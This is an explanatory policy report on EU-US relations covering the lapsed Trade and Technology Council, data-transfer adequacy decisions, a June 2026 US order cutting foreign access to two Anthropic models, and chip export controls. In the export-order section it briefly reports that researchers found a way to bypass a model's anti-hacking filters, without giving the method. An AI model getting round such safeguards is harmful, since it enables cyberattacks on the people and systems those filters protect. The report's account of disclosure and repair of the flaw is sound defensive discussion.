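The council did much less about trade. The ministers did not settle the dispute over American steel and aluminium tariffs, complete an agreement on critical minerals, or get European carmakers equal treatment under the electric vehicle subsidies that Congress passed in 2022. Fahey observes that the Commission valued the council partly because it allowed calmer discussion of such disputes, but the council could not change an act of Congress. After the fourth meeting, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg judged that the two sides had yet to achieve many substantive outcomes. The fifth, in Washington in January 2024, concentrated on economic security, under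 which the firm listed supply chains, investment and export controls. By then the council's focus had largely shifted from the better market access Europeans had hoped for to the American interest in security.

### How the council lapsed

The ministers left Leuven without committing to a seventh meeting. Both sides had elections that year, and the Commission said they would use the time to reflect on lessons and possible ways forward, according to Eunews. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, a March 2025 bulletin from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, noted that at least one meeting should have taken place in late 2024 or early 2025. It forecast that the new administration would ignore the council rather than abolish it, because the council mattered little to Trump and few voters had heard of it.

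That forecast proved right, but the council had already begun to miss its meeting schedule around the end of Biden's term, when the Commission was also changing over. Ordinary turnover interrupted the council before hostility ended it. No rule required anyone to call the next meeting, so it depended on new ministers wanting one, and those who took office preferred to bargain with tariffs.

The parts that lasted were those that each side had written into its own law or published. The controls on Russia stayed in force after the meetings stopped because they were American and European regulations that officials enforced separately. The AI definitions remain available. The arrangement on chip shortages, which ministers had extended for three years at Leuven, is more doubtful because it is useful only if officials still contact each other.

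### The 2025 trade statement and Europe's digital rules

Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland on 27 July 2025. The Brussels Times reported that the two sides then issued conflicting accounts of what they had agreed. They needed almost four weeks to produce a common text. Under the Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, most European exports to the United States face a 15 percent tariff, while the EU removes its tariffs on American industrial goods. The statement is not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025), and the EU needed new legislation to carry out its side.

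Squire Patton Boggs' *EU and US Publish Joint Statement on Framework for Trade Negotiations* (2025) lists a joint commitment to address "unjustified" digital trade barriers. The two governments could agree on that word because it left open which barriers were unjustified. The main American complaint is about the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that restricts how the largest online platforms may favour their own services. EU officials consider the law justified because it applies to any company above certain thresholds, while American officials consider it a barrier because most of those companies are American.

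In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral among others, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. It would act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows an administration to investigate foreign practices and retaliate against them. In April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". The council had had a working group on platforms since 2021, so either that group had avoided the subject or American trade officials did not think its talks counted. ITIF, a Washington think tank, quotes Greer in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), which argues for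 retaliation if the US–EU talks fail.

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million. Greer responded that day by saying the EU's recent actions had put the Turnberry deal in doubt (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

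The EU had also suspended approval of the deal during the Greenland crisis. It paused work again on 23 February 2026 to seek clarity about a new move by Trump, according to Associated Press' *EU hits pause on US trade deal as it seeks clarity* (2026). By 22 May it was moving forward again, as Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news service, reported. The statement replaced the council only in that officials now handled technology disputes under it. Council officials had exchanged information with little power to trade concessions, whereas the new talks centred on concessions, and each side could threaten to withdraw the whole package over a single fine or tariff.

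### Why the EU's top court struck down two data agreements

EU law restricts the export of personal data so that companies cannot escape European privacy rules by storing files abroad. The easiest lawful route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data adequately. Transfers to that country then need no further permission. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads "adequately" to mean at a level essentially equivalent to the EU's own. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), by Max Noll, treats the amount of paperwork that democracies impose on each other's data as a measure of how far they trust each other's legal systems.

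The transatlantic data transfer arrangements, though called agreements, legally rest on a decision by the European Commission that the United States adequately protects personal data. The United States changes its own rules to obtain this decision, and European courts can then annul it even if both sides want to keep it.

| Arrangement | Start | End | Time until replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 | October 2015 | 9 months |
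| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | July 2020 | 3 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | In force in November 2026 | – |

Both annulments came in cases brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist who had complained about Facebook's transfers of his data. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had shown how widely American intelligence agencies could search data held by American companies. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled the Safe Harbour decision because American authorities could get general access to the content of communications and Europeans had no legal remedy.

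Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The court found this inadequate in 2020 because American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and the ombudsperson was neither independent of the government nor able to give the intelligence agencies binding orders. Neither this ruling nor the earlier one was based on how American companies behaved, and WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) sums up both cases as failures of privacy and redress.

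After both rulings, companies kept transferring data under standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that require the recipient to protect the data. The 2020 ruling had weakened these clauses too, because a contract between two companies cannot bind an intelligence agency. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for relying on them and ordered it to suspend its transfers of Facebook users' data. The new framework came two months later, before the order took effect.

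### How the current framework works

Suppose a Belgian employer wants an American company to run its payroll. Once the American company certifies to the US Department of Commerce that it will follow the framework's privacy principles, the employer can send it staff records as if it were in another EU country. If the company mishandles the records, an employee can complain to the company, then to an independent dispute body, and then go to arbitration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition regulator, can punish a company that breaks its public promise.

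Complaints about spying are handled separately. Biden's October 2022 executive order limits the collection of foreign communications to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. The employee complains to the Belgian data protection authority, which passes the case to an official in the office of the US Director of National Intelligence. Either side can ask the Data Protection Review Court to review that official's decision. The court is part of the Justice Department, but its judges come from outside the executive, serve fixed terms and can order the agencies to correct a violation. The complainant never learns whether the agencies had collected the data, only that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

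The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board monitors American surveillance and counterterrorism work from outside the intelligence agencies. The executive order also gives it a role in reviewing how the complaints system works. The President nominates its five members, from both parties, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms.

The negotiators created the redress mechanism through an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, although many advocacy groups thought that only an act of Congress could satisfy the EU's judges. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain this choice in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. Ordinary American courts hear only people who can prove a concrete injury, which someone under secret surveillance usually cannot do. A statute protecting a new court's judges from dismissal would almost certainly have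 led to a constitutional challenge. Under American case law, however, the executive must obey its own regulations as long as they remain in force. The Supreme Court applied that rule against President Nixon when it upheld the authority of the Watergate special prosecutor.

A president can therefore repeal these protections but cannot lawfully ignore them. Repeal would be public, and the Commission made its finding conditional on the rules staying in place. However, the order lets the president secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

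### What the General Court decided in 2025

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the 2023 decision. The court dismissed his case entirely on 3 September 2025. The judges held that the rules for appointing and dismissing members of the review court adequately protected its independence, whether a statute or an executive instrument contained them. They also held that American agencies need no prior approval to collect data in bulk, provided a court-like body can review the collection afterwards. On other points, they required protection equivalent in substance rather than identical rules (Clifford Chance, 2025).

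The General Court found the framework lawful on the facts as they stood in 2023, when the Commission adopted it. The court therefore did not decide whether the changes Trump made in 2025 have undermined it.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, disputing all the main findings on surveillance: the judges' independence, the lack of a statute, bulk collection without prior approval, and the president's power to change the permitted purposes in secret (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The other parties are the Commission, Ireland and the United States.

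### The fired watchdogs

Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump moved to remove the Democratic members of the oversight board, and two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the removals and the chair's planned departure left a single Republican on the board, which could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved. A federal judge ruled the removals unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order in July while it considered the case. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court issued a ruling about the FTC. The appeal was still unresolved in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) urged the judges to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil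 Liberties Watchdog*.

The Commission first responded that the framework applied regardless of who sat on the board (Fortune, 2025). That is legally correct, because the adequacy decision and the review court both still exist when the board lacks members. But the board was meant to check that the intelligence agencies were following the rules, and without a working majority it could not begin a new inquiry.

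The US Supreme Court created another difficulty on 29 June 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason, overturning a 1935 precedent. Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, pointed out that the Commission's adequacy decision explicitly relies on the commissioners' protection from dismissal. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published on the day of the ruling by noyb, the organisation Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision and calls for its withdrawal. A month later the chair of the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to assess the ruling's effects.

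Noll argues that an independent regulator is a precondition for any adequacy decision, because EU law requires one within the EU and requires the Commission to look for one abroad. He suggests that Trump could fix the problem with an executive order restoring the FTC's independence in European data cases, but doubts that Trump will. The officials who run the framework deny that there is a problem. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes the American director of the programme as saying that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that few complaints get that far. This does not address the critics' question of whether commissioners would use those powers against a company the president favours, now that he can fire them.

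Noyb and its critics also disagree about whether the ruling applies to the review court. Christakis, Propp and Swire make the stronger case, that it does not, though they are defending a design they have supported since 2022. The Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a president, and Congress did not create the review court's protections. The majority also left open whether its reasoning applies to judges outside the regular court system. The review court's judges kept their protection because it came from the executive itself, while a 1914 statute failed to protect the FTC's commissioners, which is the reverse of what people usually expect from formal law.

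In November 2026 the framework had more than 3,700 participating organisations, according to Duball. A Commission official said the effect of the ruling was under "ongoing assessment". The Court of Justice had not decided Latombe's appeal, and Schrems was preparing a new case but had not filed it.

### Why one survived and the other did not

A plausible explanation is that the council depended on ministers' goodwill, while court rulings and large commercial interests force governments to rebuild the data agreements. The record up to 2023 supports this. A court twice struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies relied on, and each time the EU and the US negotiated a replacement that limited American surveillance further. No company immediately lost a contract when the council failed to meet, so governments had less commercial pressure to revive it.

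But this cannot be why the framework survived Trump's return, since no court has struck it down in that time. The more important difference is that the framework continues if governments do nothing. An adequacy decision stays in force until the Commission withdraws it or a court annuls it, whereas the council existed only as long as ministers kept arranging meetings. An uninterested administration could therefore let the council lapse, but it would have to repeal something to end the framework.

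Commercial interests probably explain why the Trump administration has not repealed Biden's executive order. In a January 2025 statement quoted by Fortune, Schrems said he could hardly imagine the order surviving under Trump. It was still in force eighteen months later, although Trump had revoked many of Biden's other orders. Repealing it would have endangered the European business of the technology companies that his administration was defending against EU fines.

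Commercial interests alone do not make an arrangement stable. The Turnberry deal affects far more commerce than the council did, yet the two sides have repeatedly paused it or threatened to abandon it. The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, an earlier attempt at a full trade agreement, had strong business support and still failed. Businesses in trade talks often have to press for a benefit they do not yet have, whereas the companies in the data framework are protecting a right they already use and can see what losing it would cost.

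A third replacement is also less certain than the first two suggest. Barack Obama's administration negotiated Privacy Shield, and Biden's negotiated its successor. Trump's first administration opened talks after the 2020 ruling but left office without a deal, and the three-year gap included the first half of Biden's term. No president who distrusts the EU has yet completed a replacement, which would require accepting tighter limits on American intelligence agencies to satisfy a European court.

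Because so much commerce depends on one decision, the Commission has strong reasons not to look too closely at whether American protection is still adequate. It adopted the framework against the European Parliament's non-binding advice, and nearly five months after *Slaughter* it had not announced a conclusion about the FTC. The companies' interest in uninterrupted transfers helps protect the framework from political turnover, but it also makes it harder for European officials to admit that the safeguards have weakened.

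The damage from another annulment would depend on the reason for it. If the Court of Justice objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses, which European regulators enforce and most transatlantic transfers already use, as Christakis and his co-authors note. The surveillance safeguards would still cover those transfers. If the court instead accepted Latombe's arguments about surveillance, its ruling would undermine the clauses too, and companies would again be waiting for an American president to sign a new order.

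## The US order that cut foreign access to two AI models in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the most capable AI models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide the same day, and the department lifted the restriction 18 days later. A private letter from one cabinet secretary was enough to cut off the models, whereas ending the data framework would take a public repeal or a court ruling. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

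### From release to restoration

In April Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos that could outperform people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Such a model can help attackers as well as defenders, so the company offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small number of these partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking.

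Anthropic received the order three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
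| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Over 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, also kept access to the preview version of Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access but did not get it.

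### How access to a model became an export

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a French colleague in the same office, the designs count as exported to France. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

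Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied this rule through an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. In a copy seen by Bloomberg, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreign person in the world.

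It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but not the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no underlying technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

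The government's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this transfers the technology, access might count as release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by analogy with ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports explicitly exclude the compiled version. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case was no longer urgent, but the legal question remained unsettled.

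The procedure, like the legal theory, was unusual. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had gone through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The diplomats responsible for relations with the affected allies therefore had no formal say.

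Anthropic could not comply by blocking only foreigners because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking users' locations would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Many requests do not come from an identifiable person, because companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A bank in New York, for example, might send questions from employees of thirty nationalities through a single account. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a system of checks.

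### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass some of those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the reported behaviour was minor and that weaker models could do the same things. Its later tests found that one of those weaker models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so blocking foreign access to Fable 5 would not have kept this capability from foreign users.

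Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling a model over each narrow failure would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the letter gave no specific reason. Kessler later said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI safety institute. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if Commerce thought even very strong safeguards were too weak for such a capable model.

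Allies had another reason to wonder about the motive for the order. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" on social media. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. The motive mattered because allies could hope to win exemptions from a security measure by showing that they would use the models safely, but little they did would matter if the order was part of a domestic feud.

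### The "trusted partners" proposal

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several members suggested to Lutnick that "trusted partners" should be exempt from the ban, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Diplomats told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Emmanuel Macron, the host, led the talks and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

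The allies argued that G7 countries with the best models could defend themselves better against China, an argument that might appeal to Washington. They got no agreement on access, but the leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects. Macron said he expected progress in the coming weeks.

The phrase "trusted partners" already had a domestic meaning. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June let developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, meaning a list of American organisations that he could change at any time. The exemption extended to their foreign employees, so a German engineer could use the model at an approved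 American company but not at a bank in Frankfurt.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls altogether, so allies no longer needed an exemption. In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described a US-led "trusted partner" coalition only as a reported initiative. Allied access to Mythos 5 instead depended on case-by-case talks involving Anthropic and the US government.

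### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

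According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to important new models and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is, so that governments would have an agreed standard for when to act.

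These terms were between a company and its own government, and gave allies no right to notice, consultation or exemption in a future case. The voluntary scheme of 2 June had also become harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at [its] disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

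Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 at first went back only to American organisations. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European allies were still demanding access to Mythos on the eve of the alliance's meeting in Ankara on 7 July. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September. The agency did not have the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

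The order probably caused only part of that delay. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* shows that Anthropic had offered ENISA access before 12 June, but that the two had not yet agreed on how the agency would use the model securely. Reaching that agreement would have taken time even without the order.

### How allies reacted

European leaders were careful in public because they were still asking for access. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that they were expected to stay out of the quarrel over Anthropic and lobby for Europe to count as a trusted partner. Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said it was in the "mutual interest" for Europeans to use the best models. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for close coordination with Washington but said Europe needed to catch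 up.

Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to the Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). He warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Some European lawmakers described American control over access as a "kill switch".

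Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE said that the order showed how Europe and Canada could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 lunch that democracies should make sure they produced the second most capable AI as well as the first, so that the world's two AI powers would not be the United States and China. Uljan Sharka, head of the Italian AI company Domyn, blamed Anthropic rather than Washington, saying that the company had forced the government to act by advertising how good its models were at finding software flaws.

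Objections also came from inside the United States. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office questioned what the new use of export controls would mean for the wider AI industry. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to all.

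### Europe's technological sovereignty package

Technological sovereignty is a state's or bloc's ability to obtain and run the technology it needs without another state's permission. The June order vividly illustrated the case for it, but the European Commission had already presented the EU's main plan for achieving it. That plan, the technological sovereignty package, was released on 3 June after several postponements, nine days before Lutnick's letter.

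The package has four parts: two proposed laws, an open-source software strategy, and a plan for using digital technology and AI in energy (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). One law, the Chips Act 2.0, would support the design and manufacture of advanced chips and limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The other, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would support European AI and cloud services. Its goal is to triple the continent's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Chandler's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

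The sums attached to the package are large, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that they are mostly targets for investment the Commission hopes to mobilise rather than budgets.

| Area | Headline figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | An additional €120 billion |
| Data centres | €200 billion by 2036 |
| Cloud, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres) | €100 billion |
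| Open-source software | €2 billion over seven years |

Even if the money arrives, the package would do little about a sudden loss of access in the next few years. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve both laws, and the data centres will take years to build. More computing power would let European companies train and run larger models, but would not by itself produce one as capable as Mythos. European data centres would still depend heavily on American-designed chips, whose export Washington has controlled for years.

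Member states also disagree about how far to reduce their reliance on American suppliers, with France and the eastern members furthest apart. The order may not have narrowed that disagreement. It strengthened France's argument that American supply can stop without warning, but governments that rely on American troops still had reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Von der Leyen was promoting European alternatives while asking for access to American models, and that request would have been harder to make if her support for the alternatives had looked hostile.

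Some later steps did respond to events after the package. The European Parliament debated it on 16 June, when the two models were offline, and Macron promised extra funding the next day. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that seeks structured access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Bitter argues that the order accelerated an existing drive for sovereignty. That is plausible, although one of the programmes Bitter cites, the EU's InvestAI, dates from February 2025 and so cannot have been a response to the order.

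### Unreliable supplier or successful pressure

Much of the record supports the view that allies cannot rely on access to American AI. Commerce exempted no ally, not even Britain, whose AI safety institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Commerce first relaxed the ban for American organisations, and it kept the power to impose another.

The order did limited practical harm, however, because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days and users could switch to older models or those of other companies. Few organisations had had time to become dependent on it. An order against a model that European hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

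There is little evidence that pressure from allies led to the reversal, although its speed has encouraged a more hopeful reading that pressure from allies and business works. G7 governments asked for a trusted partners scheme and did not get one, and Lutnick attributed the relaxation in his letters to Anthropic's safeguards and commitments. He may have had the allies in mind without saying so, but nothing in the terms he set reflects their requests.

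Commercial pressure on both the government and Anthropic is a better explanation. American companies had lost access to a leading product, and one customer had gone to court. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the government's ability to turn off its models threatened that plan. The company therefore had a strong incentive to give Commerce more influence over future releases. Commercial pressure helped restore foreign access quickly, but it left Washington with more control over the models than before.

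At the Bonn summit, foreign demands succeeded where a powerful group at home already wanted the same thing. In June 2026, allies had such a group on their side, American users who had also lost access, largely by accident, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones and had to cut off both. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their users were foreign nationals and to prepare to block or reroute their access. If AI providers also learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off Europeans while Americans kept working, and the company losing sales would be the main American interest left to object.

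## Chip export controls and the Pax Silica agreement

Washington needed only one letter to cut foreigners off from two AI models, because an American company ran them. It cannot keep advanced chips out of China alone, because some of the machines needed to make them come only from Dutch and Japanese companies. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of those machines, and they have kept the restrictions through several changes of government. Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025, covers the same supply chain and includes many more countries, but has so far required much less of them.

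### Why a few countries can control advanced chips

Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, designs its chips in California, mostly with American software. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them and makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with light. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. They cost well over $100 million each and contain German mirrors and a light source developed in San Diego. ASML also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and its only rival for the advanced models is Nikon of Japan. Another Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, makes nearly all the machines that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals,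 and Japanese firms make most of those chemicals. American companies are strongest in the tools that deposit, etch and inspect each layer of a chip.

A buyer that loses access to any of these steps may need many years to replace it, so a handful of governments can limit who makes advanced chips, but only if they act together. If American toolmakers stop selling to China and Tokyo Electron offers a similar tool, the Americans lose the sale and China still gets its factory.

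### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export AI chips above a set performance level, and equipment for advanced chip factories, to China. It also forbade Americans to help such factories without a licence, and American engineers left Chinese plants within days.

The department used the foreign direct product rule to reach companies outside the United States. The rule applies American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology. For example, if a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. Neither company is American, but TSMC's factory relies on American tools. TSMC complies because losing those tools would harm it far more than losing one customer. Washington had already used the rule in 2020 to make TSMC stop supplying the Chinese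 company Huawei.

The first version left gaps in equipment, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell many machines that their American competitors could not.

### How the Netherlands and Japan followed

Dutch, Japanese and American officials reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment exports in Washington in January 2023 but never published a text. Each government then acted under its own law, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China. The Dutch regulation, in force since 1 September 2023, requires a licence to export certain advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines outside the EU. The Dutch government relied on a clause in EU law that lets member states add their own controls for public security, so it did not need the other members' votes. Japan's trade ministry added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list in July 2023.

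At the start of 2024 the Dutch government partly withdrew a licence, and ASML had to cancel deliveries to Chinese customers. This is cooperation in Keohane's strict sense, because the government gave up sales it would otherwise have allowed.

It is hard to tell how much the Dutch export controls reflect the government's own convictions and how much they reflect American pressure. The Dutch government gave its own security reasons, including the military use of advanced chips. But the United States also had leverage because it could restrict ASML's sales directly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its rules to some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories because they contained American parts. ASML then needed American permission to sell these machines, even though they were built in the Netherlands. The Dutch government put the same machines under its own licensing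 in September 2024, so ASML could apply there instead.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were threatening to use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron if their governments did not tighten controls further. When the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. An ally could avoid American jurisdiction by adopting similar rules, as EU countries had done with the controls on Russia.

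The Dutch rules have also stayed in force through changes of government. The cabinet that wrote them collapsed over asylum policy a week after publishing them, and two new governments have taken office since. Ministers extended the rules in 2024 and 2025. Like the data framework, a licensing rule continues until someone repeals it, and a Dutch minister who repealed one would expect the United States to replace it with its own.

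That protection may not be enough for Congress. The proposed MATCH Act would let Washington block ASML from selling and servicing its less advanced machines in China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that these machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue. By June the bill had cleared a committee, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington arguing that existing restrictions were sufficient. That month, American officials accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence for the claim.

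### American reversals since 2025

While Congress pressed allies to restrict more, the White House loosened the American controls on chips.

| Date | American decision on AI chips |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell Nvidia's best chips to China; Nvidia designs slower versions |
| October 2023 | Restricts the slower versions; Nvidia designs the H20, which is slower still |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 |
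| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that China may buy the H200, in return for 25 percent |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department writes the H200 policy into its rules, with a cap on volume |

Within eight months, the administration went from banning the H20 to approving the H200, which has about six times the processing power. It argued that Chinese developers who buy from Nvidia stay dependent on American technology and give Huawei less business. ASML could make the same argument for selling its older chipmaking machines. But there is a case for treating machines more strictly, because they can produce chips for decades, while a chip only loses value after it is sold.

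The administration also used export controls to bargain with China. In May 2025 it restricted chip design software, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal on Chinese rare earths, metals that many industries need. That autumn it extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, then suspended the change for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. The Biden administration had told allies that the controls protected security and were not for bargaining. Dutch officials now have to consider that ASML might give up sales to support a policy that Washington later trades away.

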